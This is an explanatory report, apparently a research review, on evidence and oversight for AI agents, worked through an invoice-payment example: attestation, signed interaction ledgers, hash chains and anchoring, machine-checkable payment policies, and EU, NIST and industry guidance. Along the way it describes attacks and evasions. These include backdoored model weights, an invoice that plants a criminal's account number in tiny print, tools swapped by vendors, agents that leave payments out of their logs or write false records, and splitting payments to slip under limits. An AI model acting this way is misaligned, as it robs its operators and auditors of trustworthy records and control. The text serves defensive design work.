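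But this overhead comes from current methods rather than a fundamental limit, and Zhou gives no reason why a future proof couldn't take less computation than the task itself. Enclaves already avoid most of the extra computation, as Zhou notes, by relying on trust in the manufacturer instead. Their overhead is 3% to 16%.

In the second part, Zhou attributes the large amount of computation needed for checking to unrestricted tools, but the argument is about repeating the model's calculation, which takes just as much computation when the tools are restricted. A table of correct results wouldn't help much. With 10,000 suppliers and amounts up to 5,000 euros in steps of one cent, `draft_payment` accepts 5 billion combinations, not counting account numbers, and whether each payment is legitimate depends on which invoice arrives.

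Zhou bases the third part on Rice's theorem, which rules out any method of deciding for every program whether its output is safe. The theorem holds however much computing power the verifier has, so it doesn't establish a trade-off between security and performance. Zhou calls the trilemma informal and leaves a rigorous proof to future work. The trilemma is better understood as a warning that checking adds overhead, which can range from a few per cent to many times the work of the task itself.

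### Unsafe models and changed tools

Attestation and cryptographic proofs cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a good one. If the developer's staff had hidden a backdoor in the weights before the provider published the weights' hash, the hash would still match on every request and every proof would pass. An attested evaluation would reveal the backdoor only if its questions happened to trigger it. Neither attestation nor proofs would stop the invoice fraud that uses tiny print, nor would a replay check.

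The evidence doesn't cover the agent's tools either. Zhou warns that an agent whose model runs in an enclave can still acquire tools that nobody approved. In the invoice example, the model runs in the enclave, but the agent's program runs at the firm and `draft_payment` runs on the vendor's server. If the vendor added `update_supplier`, the model's report would not change.

The firm could extend attestation to these other parts. It could run the agent's program in an enclave, with published code that blocks any tool not in the approved manifest. The vendor could do the same with its server. New code behind `draft_payment` would then produce a new measurement even if the tool's name and description stayed the same, a change that manifest hashes don't detect when the vendor keeps its code secret. The measurement still wouldn't reflect changes in outside services the server uses, such as the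 one behind the documentation tool that Chen and colleagues tested.

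## Tamper-evident records of what agents did

Suppose the firm finds that it has paid the paper supplier 4,840 euros for an invoice of 1,840. A hardware report could show which model was running, but not which agent introduced the wrong amount. To find that out, the firm needs records of the messages its agents sent each other. Anyone who might be at fault, including the firm itself, has a reason to change those records.

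### Why ordinary traces are weak evidence

Developers commonly monitor agents with OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what a program does. It stores a run as a tree of entries called spans. Each span covers one step, such as a model call or a tool call, and contains the step's time, input and output and the identifier of the step that led to it. Zhou examined 10,796 of these traces from an Nvidia research assistant under 22 kinds of attack, and identified three weaknesses:

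- Only identifiers link the spans, so anyone who can write to the storage can change, delete or reorder them without leaving a sign.
- A span contains the name of a function, but no verified identity for the agent that called it.
- Spans contain the full text of inputs and outputs. A trace of the invoice agent would include suppliers' account numbers.

These weaknesses matter little to a developer looking for a bug. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, note that such tools assume a cooperative operator who both writes and reads the logs. A supplier or bank disputing a payment has no reason to accept a log that the firm could have edited.

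### Three linked records

Zhou proposes a ledger of interaction records. An interaction record is a signed entry stating which agent sent what to whom, with hashes in place of the content. When the batch agent tells the payment agent to pay the paper supplier, the record would contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 3 |
| Time | 10:04:12 |
| Sender and receiver | Batch agent, payment agent |
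| Certificates | A hash of each agent's certificate |
| Input | A hash of the instruction |
| Output | A hash of the payment agent's reply |
| Replay data | Random seed, model version and hash of the tool manifest |
| Previous record | A hash of record 2 |
| Signatures | One from each agent |

The certificate hashes tie the exchange to the tools and limits the firm had approved for each agent at that time. The replay data lets an auditor rerun the model. The agents' operators keep the texts, and in an investigation the auditor requests them and checks them against the hashes. Zhou's formal definition has only one signature field, although the design requires both agents to sign, so an implementation would need a second field.

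The previous-record field turns separate entries into a hash chain. In the invoice example, a1, a2 and a3 stand for the hashes of the three instructions:

```
record 1   manager → invoice agent       input a1   previous: none
record 2   invoice agent → batch agent   input a2   previous: h1 = SHA-256(record 1)
record 3   batch agent → payment agent   input a3   previous: h2 = SHA-256(record 2)
```

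Suppose the invoice agent caused the error by writing 4,840 in record 2's instruction, and someone tries to hide this by replacing a2 with the hash of an instruction to pay 1,840. The altered record 2 no longer hashes to h2, but record 3 still contains h2, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

The culprit could repair the break by updating the hash in record 3 and in any later records. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, has a log with this weakness. Someone with full control of the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the rest of the chain. Signatures make this harder because the original signatures on record 2 don't match the altered instruction. If the signatures also cover the previous-record field, those on record 3 fail too. To hide the change, the culprit would need the private keys of all three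 agents.

The checks take little time. In Zhou's tests, adding a record took 0.45 milliseconds, and checking a ledger of 100,000 records took 3.5 seconds.

### Why both sides sign

Suppose an outside company runs the payment agent. The firm says its batch agent ordered a payment of 1,840 euros, and the company says the order was for 4,840. If only the payment agent had signed the record, the company could have entered the hash of any instruction. With both signatures, the auditor can hash each side's version of the instruction, and only one will match the hash that both agents signed.

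Zhou's replay checks also depend on the sender's signature. Without it, a compromised agent could invent an input that makes its output look legitimate.

Two signatures are less useful if one party holds both keys, because a firm that runs both agents could sign a record of an exchange that never took place. The receiver could also carry out an instruction and then refuse to sign, leaving the sender without a complete record. To guard against this, the bank could reject any payment order that arrives without a record signed by both agents.

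### Events missing from the log

A valid signature or hash chain covers only the entries in the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and all its signatures and hashes are correct, but the company's mail gateway shows four such emails from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

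Zhao proves that no check of the agent's own log can settle such a question. Applied to payments, the argument compares two possible histories:

1. The invoice agent made payments A and B, and the manager had authorized both.
2. The agent also made payment C without authorization, and its program left C out of the log.

The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can't conclude that the manager authorized every payment. Storing copies of the log's hashes elsewhere doesn't help, because the hashes are identical too. But the bank's own list of payments would include C.

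Disproving the claim is easier, because one unauthorized payment is enough if the list of authorizations is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs a record that would show every payment, written by someone other than the agent's operator. Without one, Zhao says the auditor should report that the claim is undecidable and name the missing record. The payment record must also be detailed enough. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in the AIMS draft include the requested action but not its arguments, so a conforming record could show a call to `draft_payment` without the account or the amount.

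Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on working agents in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's program write false records in 28 runs. The program left out the model's reply in half the runs and added a sentence the model had not written in the other half. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, expects one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, 19 of 28 unmodified runs had incomplete records. Dai and colleagues found such gaps to be a minority across all the agents they tested, but a reader can't tell from a record whether it has one. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a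 record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Careful readers often miss alterations to a record. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, one of the best AI readers flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers detected far more alterations by keeping a second, separate log of the traffic between the agent's program and the model, then comparing the two logs in both directions. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

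The second log in that test came from the researchers' own test environment. A firm would need someone else to write its second log. The model provider could do this, since its stored copies of the calls matched the researchers' log byte for byte. The bank is the obvious choice for payments.

### Missing endings and conflicting histories

A hash chain also doesn't show where the log should end. If someone deletes record 3 in the invoice example, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* lets an auditor detect the deletion by comparing the log with a separately stored copy of its latest hash and entry count.

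A dishonest operator could also fork the ledger by keeping two versions, showing one to the bank and the other to the auditor. Both could begin with the same records and be valid throughout.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that addresses both problems. It groups events into batches of 100 and computes a Merkle tree for each batch. The recorder hashes every event, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any of the 100 events changes the root. Someone can prove that an event belongs to the batch by disclosing seven other hashes, without showing the other 99 events. The recorder also links the batches:

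```
batch hash 8 = SHA-256(Merkle root 8, batch hash 7)
```

It then publishes each batch hash on a blockchain, a step called anchoring. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and tested which layers detected the changes:

| Type of tampering | Hash chain | Hash chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
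| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Creating a fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. These results mainly confirm that the design works as intended. The Merkle trees detect a change only if the intruder can't replace the stored roots too. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, after a break-in, detecting whether the end of the record was cut off requires a copy on another machine. Their recorder also can't detect events that never reached it.

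Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper describes the 48 microseconds as added delay, but plain logging took 20, so the added delay is about 28 microseconds.

The recorder stores more about each action than Zhou's record does, including the call the model proposed, the call that ran, any human approval and hashes of the documents the agent had read. In the fraud with tiny print, these hashes would help an investigator trace the criminal's account number back to the invoice.

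### Several operators, public logs and outside timestamps

Zhou's basic design has one ledger operator, such as the firm itself, and assumes that it won't omit or reorder records. That assumption sits badly with Zhou's claim that no party can delete or reorder records undetected. There are several ways to rely less on the operator:

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several operators approve each record | Enough honest operators | Slower, and the operators must compare their ledgers |
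| Public log | Independent parties who monitor the log | Reveals when interactions take place |
| Timestamp authority | An authority that all parties trust | Could timestamp both versions of a fork |
| Public blockchain | A blockchain that stays available | Fees, and a delay before each anchor |

If one of three operators may be dishonest, Zhou's rule would require two to approve each record. The dishonest operator then can't block a record that the other two accept. But it could approve one version of a record with one honest operator and a conflicting version with the other, so the operators need to compare ledgers.

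A public log would work like certificate transparency for websites. Its operator regularly signs a Merkle root for all the entries. Independent monitors check that each new root extends the previous one and compare the roots they receive. If the operator showed the bank and the auditor different histories, the roots would differ.

A timestamp authority signs a record's hash together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then. It doesn't usually check whether the record conflicts with another, so a dishonest operator could have two versions of the same ledger timestamped.

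A blockchain makes a conflicting anchor visible to everyone, and the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues think using a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when organisations haven't chosen a neutral third party. They estimate, from measured usage and assumed prices, that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

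An intruder could still rewrite any events the operator hasn't yet anchored. At one event per second, those are at most the last 100 seconds of events. An invoice agent that produces 50,000 events a year would need almost 18 hours to fill a batch, so its operator should anchor at fixed intervals instead. At the same price per anchor, hourly anchoring would cost about 20 dollars a year.

### One gap in a chain of five agents

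Even a tamper-proof ledger is of limited use if one link in a chain of agents is unverifiable. Suppose five agents handle an invoice in turn. The first three are the invoice agent, the batch agent and a matching agent, which compares each invoice with a purchase order. A payment agent then pays, and a reporting agent updates the accounts. An auditor wants to trace each agent's output back to the manager's instruction, and there are two possible gaps:

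| Agent | No gaps | Nobody can replay the matching agent's model | The record from agent 1 to agent 2 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice agent | Traceable | Traceable | Traceable |
| 2. Batch agent | Traceable | Traceable | Not traceable |
| 3. Matching agent | Traceable | Not traceable | Not traceable |
| 4. Payment agent | Traceable | Not traceable | Not traceable |
| 5. Reporting agent | Traceable | Not traceable | Not traceable |

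If nobody can replay the matching agent's model, a replay of the payment agent can only show that it processed its input correctly. The input itself might have come from an undeclared model. If the record from the invoice agent to the batch agent is missing, the auditor doesn't know what the batch agent received and can't replay it on the right input. Zhou calls the positions of these gaps the chain's verifiability depth and its auditability depth, and the smaller of the two determines how far the auditor can get:

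```
usable depth = min(verifiability depth, auditability depth) = min(3, 2) = 2
```

If both gaps occurred together, the usable depth would be 2, and only the invoice agent's output would be traceable. The definition is flawed at the end of the chain because a depth of 5 could mean either that all five agents are verifiable or that the fifth isn't.

Records made after a gap can still be useful. The auditor could use the signatures to determine which agent sent the wrong amount to the payment agent. Zhou also lets a chain recover at a checkpoint, such as a human review, a model in an enclave or a second run of the task. If the manager compared the proposed payment with the original invoice, she could catch the error without knowing which model had produced it.

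Zhou recommends placing models with consistent outputs in the middle of a chain and less consistent ones at the end, where no other agent depends on them. That is poor advice for payments, because the last agent in a chain often moves the money.

The theorem also treats each agent as either verified or not, but replay checks leave some doubt about each one. If 200 passed checks limit each agent's failures to 2.3% of prompts, as in Zhou's example, up to 11.5% of tasks could involve a failure by at least one of five agents.

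### The audit architecture proposed at the IETF

When agents belong to different companies, the companies need compatible records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which one made the mistake.

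Their architecture has four types of record, which would cover the invoice example as follows:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The manager tells the invoice agent to pay the paper supplier |
| Delegation | The invoice agent gives the batch agent authority to spend up to 2,000 euros |
| Action | The payment agent calls `draft_payment` |
| Authorization transition | The manager lowers the invoice agent's limit to 1,000 euros |

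Every record contains a shared trace identifier and a reference to the event that led to it. An auditor can therefore follow a payment back to the manager's instruction, even if several companies hold the records. The auditor can also replay the authorization transitions in sequence to see what each agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Two optional services strengthen the records. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record, and a transparency log issues a receipt showing that the record existed when the log received it. The records are for investigating what happened afterwards, and the architecture doesn't cover using them to stop an action.

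The draft is inconsistent about who writes action records. One passage assigns them to the agent, while others describe records made where the action takes effect, based on what the service observed rather than what the agent reported. By Zhao's argument, only the second arrangement would reveal a payment the agent left out. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators conspire.

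In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to start a working group on the subject. The other proponents were Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. According to the IETF's summary of its Vienna meeting later that month, three of the five exploratory sessions concerned communication and coordination between AI agents, but AUDIT was not listed.

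Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft in September. It is an individual proposal with no formal standing in the IETF. Flanagan reports that the AUDIT session took place in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The IETF excluded presentations of proposed solutions from the agenda and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter.

### What the records reveal

Replacing content with hashes protects it only if nobody can guess the content. Zhou hashes inputs and outputs without adding random data. Suppose an outsider knows the wording of the invoice agent's instructions but not which supplier the firm paid or how much. If there are 5 billion possible combinations of supplier and amount, one graphics card could hash every possible instruction within minutes and find the one that matches the recorded hash.

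The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the agent adds to the text before hashing it. The firm gives the salt only to the auditor, along with the text. Without the salt, an outsider can't check a guess at the text against the hash.

Salts also matter when the firm has to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, can delete the encrypted content of old records without breaking the hash chain, because the chain depends on hashes of the content. If those hashes were unsalted, or if the firm kept the salt, someone could still confirm a guess about the deleted content, so the firm should delete the salt as well.

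Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand needs only three keys. But the recorder derives all the keys in a batch from a single batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every event in the batch.

A trace identifier that follows a task across services allows the linking that worries Flanagan, even if the records contain no content. Her example is a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it. Public logs also leak information, because even an entry that contains only a hash shows that an interaction took place.

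With Zhou's BBS+ variant, the invoice agent could prove to the bank that its credential tier was high enough without revealing its list of tools. In Zhou's test, where an agent disclosed 6 of 16 fields, producing the proof took 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8. Most of the checking time comes from the signature method itself, since a fully disclosed BBS+ certificate still took 12.3 milliseconds to check.

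Fourteen milliseconds is a small delay for a tool call, which Zhou says typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. But selective disclosure doesn't prevent people from linking an agent's records if the ledger keeps its present format, because each interaction record contains a hash of the agent's certificate. Anyone who sees the same hash in two records can tell that they are about the same agent.

### Records that outlast their signatures

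A firm may need to prove in 2033 what its agents did in 2026. By then, the agents' certificates will have expired, and someone may have stolen their keys or broken the signature method. A forger could use either weakness to sign new records and date them 2026. An auditor therefore needs the old certificates, evidence of whether they were valid at the time, and proof that the record existed before the signature method became unsafe.

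An outside timestamp can supply that proof. But timestamps usually rely on signatures too, so the firm has to renew them before the old signature method becomes unsafe. To do this, it obtains a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers both the record and the old timestamp. Switching to a new signature method, as Zhou's framework allows, protects only future records unless the firm also renews the evidence for old ones.

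The December 2026 statement by Anthropic and OpenAI gives firms a reason to plan for this now. It leaves open whether SHA-256, as well as Ed25519, is affected. A known long-term problem with BBS+ signatures is that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge them.

With a weak hash function, a dishonest sender might be able to write two instructions with the same hash, one to pay 1,840 euros and another to pay 4,840. The sender could then send one and later show the auditor the other, and both would match the signed record.

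To prevent this, the firm has to hash the original texts again with a stronger hash function and have the new hashes timestamped before the old function becomes unsafe. A new timestamp on the old hash wouldn't be enough. The firm can't rehash any text it has already deleted for privacy reasons.

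## Writing requirements for tools and models that a machine can check

Manifest hashes, hardware reports and signed records give a firm evidence about its agent. Someone still has to decide which evidence a payment needs and what should happen if it is missing. Zhou starts from three requirements for any system of agents:

| Requirement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Capability integrity | Cryptography ties each agent's identity to its model and to every tool it can call. Any change cancels the credential until a person or organisation approves the new set. |
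| Behavioural verifiability | Someone other than the agent can check that it ran the computation it declared. |
| Interaction auditability | Every exchange between agents, or between an agent and a person, leaves a tamper-evident record from which an investigator can reconstruct events. |

The definitions do not prescribe a method, so a hardware report, a replay check or a cryptographic proof could each satisfy behavioural verifiability. Zhou calls the three requirements minimum conditions and argues that a system needs all of them at once.

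### Whether a system needs all three

The argument relies on a list of twelve attacks. Zhou removes one requirement at a time and counts the attacks that then have no defence:

| Missing requirement | Attacks without a defence |
|---|---|
| Capability integrity | 6: an added tool, a replaced tool and four attacks on delegation |
| Behavioural verifiability | 3: a substituted model, blame shifting between agents, and output altered to include harmful links |
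| Interaction auditability | 4: altered records, blame shifting and two attacks that inject instructions |
| None | 0 |

Blame shifting appears twice because settling such a dispute takes both a record of the input and a second run of the model.

The logic is sound. If an attack matters and only one requirement addresses it, a system needs that requirement. But the same author chose the attacks and the requirements, so the count shows necessity only relative to this list. Three attacks, one for each requirement, would have given the same result. The attacks also vary in how much they matter in practice. The `postmark-mcp` package was a real case of replaced code, while the evidence for model substitution is weaker. Audits have found hosts whose responses differ from the declared model's, but couldn't establish why.

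Capability integrity also gets credit for preventing some delegation attacks that it does not prevent. Its definition covers an agent's model and tools and requires an unforgeable identity. This rules out a forged certificate chain, but not the other three attacks on delegation. A system could tie every agent to its exact tools and still let a batch agent with a 2,000-euro limit grant 3,000 euros to a payment agent. Attenuation prevents this and should be a fourth requirement.

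Zhou's accounts are also inconsistent. Zhou later treats blame shifting as resolved even without behavioural verifiability, and adds the two injection attacks to those that need it. That leaves four of the twelve attacks uncovered, although Zhou states in the same passage that nine remain covered.

The zero in the last row is also misleading, because the two injection attacks still succeed and the records only help an investigator trace them. The invoice with a criminal's account number in tiny print is this kind of attack, so a firm that met all three requirements could still pay the criminal. The list also leaves out other failures, such as two payment agents that overspend a shared budget, or an agent that keeps using a revoked grant. Zhou elsewhere calls the combination "necessary and sufficient", which is too strong. A firm can use the requirements as a checklist of evidence, but it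 needs its own rules for delegation, budgets, revocation and payees.

### From a vague rule to a policy

Suppose the firm's written rule is "The invoice agent may use only approved tools and models." A program can't apply this rule because the rule doesn't specify which versions are approved, how to check which version is running, or how long an approval lasts.

A condition that a program can check needs an expected value, a source that reports the current value, a maximum age for the report, and an outcome if no report arrives. For the tools, the condition might require that the firm's proxy measured the manifest hash within the last five minutes and found H1, the hash of the three approved tools.

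The firm also wants to use two models. Both have public weights. Model A runs on a host with secure hardware, and model B on a cheaper host without it. The whole policy could look like this:

```
POLICY invoice-payments, version 7
signed by:    finance manager and head of IT
valid until:  28 February 2027

APPROVED TOOLS
  manifest H1  (read_invoice, lookup_supplier, draft_payment)

APPROVED MODELS
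  model A   evidence: hardware report for this connection,
                      with weights hash W1
            payments: up to 5,000 euros
  model B   evidence: host's signed statement, and an output
                      audit passed within the last 7 days
            payments: up to 500 euros

TO CALL read_invoice OR lookup_supplier
  require  today <= valid until
  require  manifest = H1, measured by the firm's proxy
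           within the last 5 minutes

TO CALL draft_payment
  require  everything above
  require  the evidence listed for the model in use
  require  amount <= the limit for that model
  require  this month's payments + amount <= 40,000 euros
  require  payee's account = account in the firm's books

IF A REQUIREMENT IS NOT MET
  evidence missing or too old   ->  hold the call, alert the manager
  policy expired                ->  refuse the call, request approval
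  amount or account is wrong    ->  refuse the call, alert the manager
  tools or model do not match   ->  refuse the call, suspend the credential

WHO MAY APPROVE A CHANGE
  tools that move money or change records,
  and any tool's description    ->  finance manager and head of IT
  anything else                 ->  head of IT
  never                         ->  the vendor, the agent,
                                    or an agent it started
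```

Applied to some calls to `draft_payment`, it gives these results:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,840 euros, manifest H1, model A with a valid hardware report | Allowed |
| The same call while the host's reporting service is down | Held |
| The same call from model B, with its evidence | Refused, because the amount is above 500 euros |
| 1,840 euros from model A after the vendor has added `update_supplier` | Refused, and the credential is suspended |
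| 1,840 euros from model A, with the account number from the tiny print | Refused, because the account isn't in the books |

The policy stops the agent from even reading invoices after a tool changes. This is inconvenient, but a new tool's description could change how the agent uses its other tools.

The last requirement for `draft_payment` stops the fraud without any evidence about the tools or model. Other sensible rules are harder to write as conditions. The firm could reject a repeated invoice number automatically, but checking whether the paper arrived requires a delivery record that the agent may not have.

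During an update, the firm's approved list might hold both H1 and the hash of the new tool set for a day, so that agents still running the old version keep working. The firm should then remove H1, or someone could return an agent to an old version with a known weakness. The policy also needs its own signature and version number, because anyone who can edit the list can approve a tool.

The expiry date matters most for tools whose code the firm can't see, because a regular renewal prompts someone to look at them again. If a vendor rarely changes its tools, the quarterly renewal might be the only request the finance manager receives, so she would be less likely to approve it without reading it. NIST suggests another remedy for careless approvals, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance. The policy has a similar effect, because the manager approves a range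 of payments once and the program refers only the exceptions to her.

### Writing the policy in a real language

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, could hold most of these conditions. Its rules either permit or forbid an action, and it refuses anything that no rule permits. If a permitting rule and a forbidding rule both apply, the forbidding rule wins. Here are two ways to write the condition on tools:

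```
permit (principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
        action == Action::"draft_payment", resource)
when { context.manifest == "H1" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"draft_payment", resource)
when { context.manifest != "H1" };
```

The two rules behave differently if the proxy fails and a request arrives without a manifest hash. The comparison in either rule then causes an error, and Cedar ignores rules that cause errors. If the firm wrote the condition as a `permit` rule, nothing permits the payment and Cedar refuses it. If the firm wrote it as a `forbid` rule alongside a broader permission, Cedar ignores the prohibition and allows the payment. The firm can prevent this by declaring the hash a required field and rejecting requests that omit it.

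Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the surrounding program has to handle calls that the policy holds. Cedar also keeps no running totals, so a ledger has to supply the month's payments and reserve each amount.

Another candidate is Next Generation Access Control, a standard that represents users, resources and policies as a graph. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider the standard suitable for agents because it supports delegation and policies that change in response to events. A graph is well suited to recording who may use which tool, but less suited to comparing an amount with a limit.

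### Missing evidence and wrong evidence

A policy can treat missing evidence differently from evidence of a mismatch, but the one in the Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), treats them the same way. It requires each agent to present a signed manifest of its model. If the manifest or the proof that the model matches it is missing or fails a check, the agent can't take high-impact actions, and the system starts to revoke its access.

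Blocking the payment is right in both cases, but revoking the agent's credential is a harsh response to missing evidence. If a host's reporting service went down for ten minutes, every agent that relied on it would lose its credential, and the firm would have to restore them all. Administrators might then switch the check off. Holding the call protects the money just as well, provided the agent can't avoid the hold by switching to a model with weaker requirements. Under the firm's policy, switching to model B would reduce the limit to 500 euros.

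Zhou proposes reducing the authority of an agent that can't supply evidence. An agent drops one tier of privilege if its certificate makes no commitment about how closely a second run will match the first. The invoice agent has a T2 grant, so without that commitment it would count as T3. If the bank's credential required T2 and the supplier records required T3, the agent could look up suppliers but not pay them.

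The weakness of this rule is that an agent can declare its outputs statistically reproducible and keep its tier even if nobody ever tests them. The firm's policy avoids this by requiring a passed audit with a date. Zhou's replay procedure can also return "inconclusive" when an agent has made no commitment, so a policy that relies on replay needs an outcome for that result as well as for a pass and a failure.

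### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Hardware reports and second runs of a model would be excessive for an agent that suggests titles for emails. Zhou defines three governance levels, and each agent's certificate declares its level:

| Level | Intended uses | Tools | Replay checks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, compile-time safety | Payments, medical decisions, legal documents | Restricted tools only, with no code execution | More than 200 | Complete audit trail |
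| 2, sampled verification | Data processing, customer service, writing code | Some unrestricted tools | 50 in each audit cycle | Enough to trace events |
| 1, tracing afterwards | Writing help, design, looking up information | Any | None | Lightweight |

(The paper's appendix also labels the lowest level 3, apparently by mistake.)

Level 3 is a poor fit for payments, because 200 passed checks still allow failures on up to 2.3% of requests. Zhou also turns that limit around to give the number of checks, n, needed for a lower failure rate ε at an accepted risk α of being wrong:

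```
n ≥ ln(1/α) / ε
```

If the firm wanted 99% confidence that at most one invoice in 10,000 would fail, it would need

```
n ≥ ln(100) / 0.0001 = 46,052
```

passed checks. The firm handles only 10,000 invoices a year, so re-running the model before every payment would take less than a quarter as much work, provided the host offers exactly repeatable outputs.

For level 3, Zhou also recommends the small proof that two outputs match and certificates that reveal only selected fields. Both protect privacy, but neither gives stronger evidence of which model ran. Elsewhere, Zhou recommends a proof of the model's entire computation for uses such as financial settlement, but none of the three levels includes one.

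The Coalition for Secure AI grades agents separately on what they can do and on the harm they could cause. Separate grades are useful because a simple agent can still leak every supplier's bank details. An agent that only reads sensitive data has low capability but high risk, so it needs attestation of its environment and credentials that last for one task. An agent that handles financial operations scores high on both, so its controls also include continuous checks and human approval.

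Both schemes assign a grade to the whole agent or its use, although the invoice agent's actions carry very different risks. Reading an invoice changes nothing, while a new bank account in a supplier's record affects every later payment. The firm could instead grade each action:

| Stakes | Action | Evidence about tools | Evidence about the model | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read an invoice, look up a supplier | Manifest hash | Declared name and version | Hash-chained log |
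| Medium | Pay a known supplier up to 500 euros | Manifest hash with exact code hashes where available | Signed statement and regular output audits | Record signed by both agents |
| High | Pay up to 5,000 euros | As for medium, plus an attested tool server if the vendor offers one | Hardware report, or a second run before payment | Comparison with the bank's own records |
| Highest | Change a supplier's bank account | As for high | As for high | The manager phones the supplier |

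When the stakes are highest, more evidence about the model helps little. Even the declared model might propose the change in response to a forged letter, and only someone with an independent source of information can detect that. The approved manifest H1 doesn't contain `update_supplier`, so the agent can't make the change under the firm's current policy.

A compromised agent could evade grading by amount if it split a payment of 4,000 euros into eight of 500. The monthly limit caps the total, but the firm should also add up recent payments to the same supplier before it decides which evidence to require.

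### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only official text on this subject that creates legal duties, but it doesn't require cryptographic evidence of an agent's tools or model. Zhou links the three requirements to Articles 12, 43 and 72 of the Act, and notes that no implementing rules deal specifically with agents.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support the monitoring that Article 72 requires after a system goes on sale. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements resemble interaction auditability, but Article 12 doesn't require hashes or signatures, so a log that the operator could secretly edit might comply.

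Article 43 comes closer to capability integrity. After a substantial modification, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A new tool or model could meet that definition. Someone has to judge whether it does, whereas a changed manifest hash stops the agent at once.

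These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so the invoice agent would probably have no logging duty under the Act even after those dates.

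### Proposals from NIST and industry

NIST's work on agents is so far voluntary and mostly about identity. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a draft concept paper for comment on a possible demonstration project. It covers identification, authorization, delegation, logging and the origin of the data that agents receive. On changing tools, they only ask whether authorization can adapt when an agent gains access to new ones. They also ask how to make logs tamper-proof. They don't propose that an agent prove which tools it has or which model it runs.

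The project would begin with agents inside an organisation and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The finance manager's own firm could use the results, but they wouldn't cover how a bank should assess another company's agent.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on the public comments for its August post, in which it doesn't ask for evidence of an agent's tools or model. NIST promised a second post on design principles for agent identity systems, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October.

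The Coalition for Secure AI asks for more in its guidance, approved in March 2026. The guidance uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options, as technical standards do, but it binds only organisations that choose to adopt it. For tasks that demand higher assurance, an agent must have a signed manifest with its code hash, version and signer, and must prove while running that the loaded code matches the manifest. The guidance's principles extend this to the model, and treat a swapped model with unchanged credentials as a distinct threat.

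Evidence of tools is weaker, because the agent "may" carry its set of tools as a claim, alongside its model version and settings, and each organisation decides which claims to make mandatory. In one of the guidance's examples of failure, an attacker tricks an invoice agent with broad access into altering supplier records and starting fraudulent payments. Yet if a vendor added an `update_supplier` tool to its own server, the agent's code hash and model would stay the same, and the agent could still meet every mandatory requirement for evidence.

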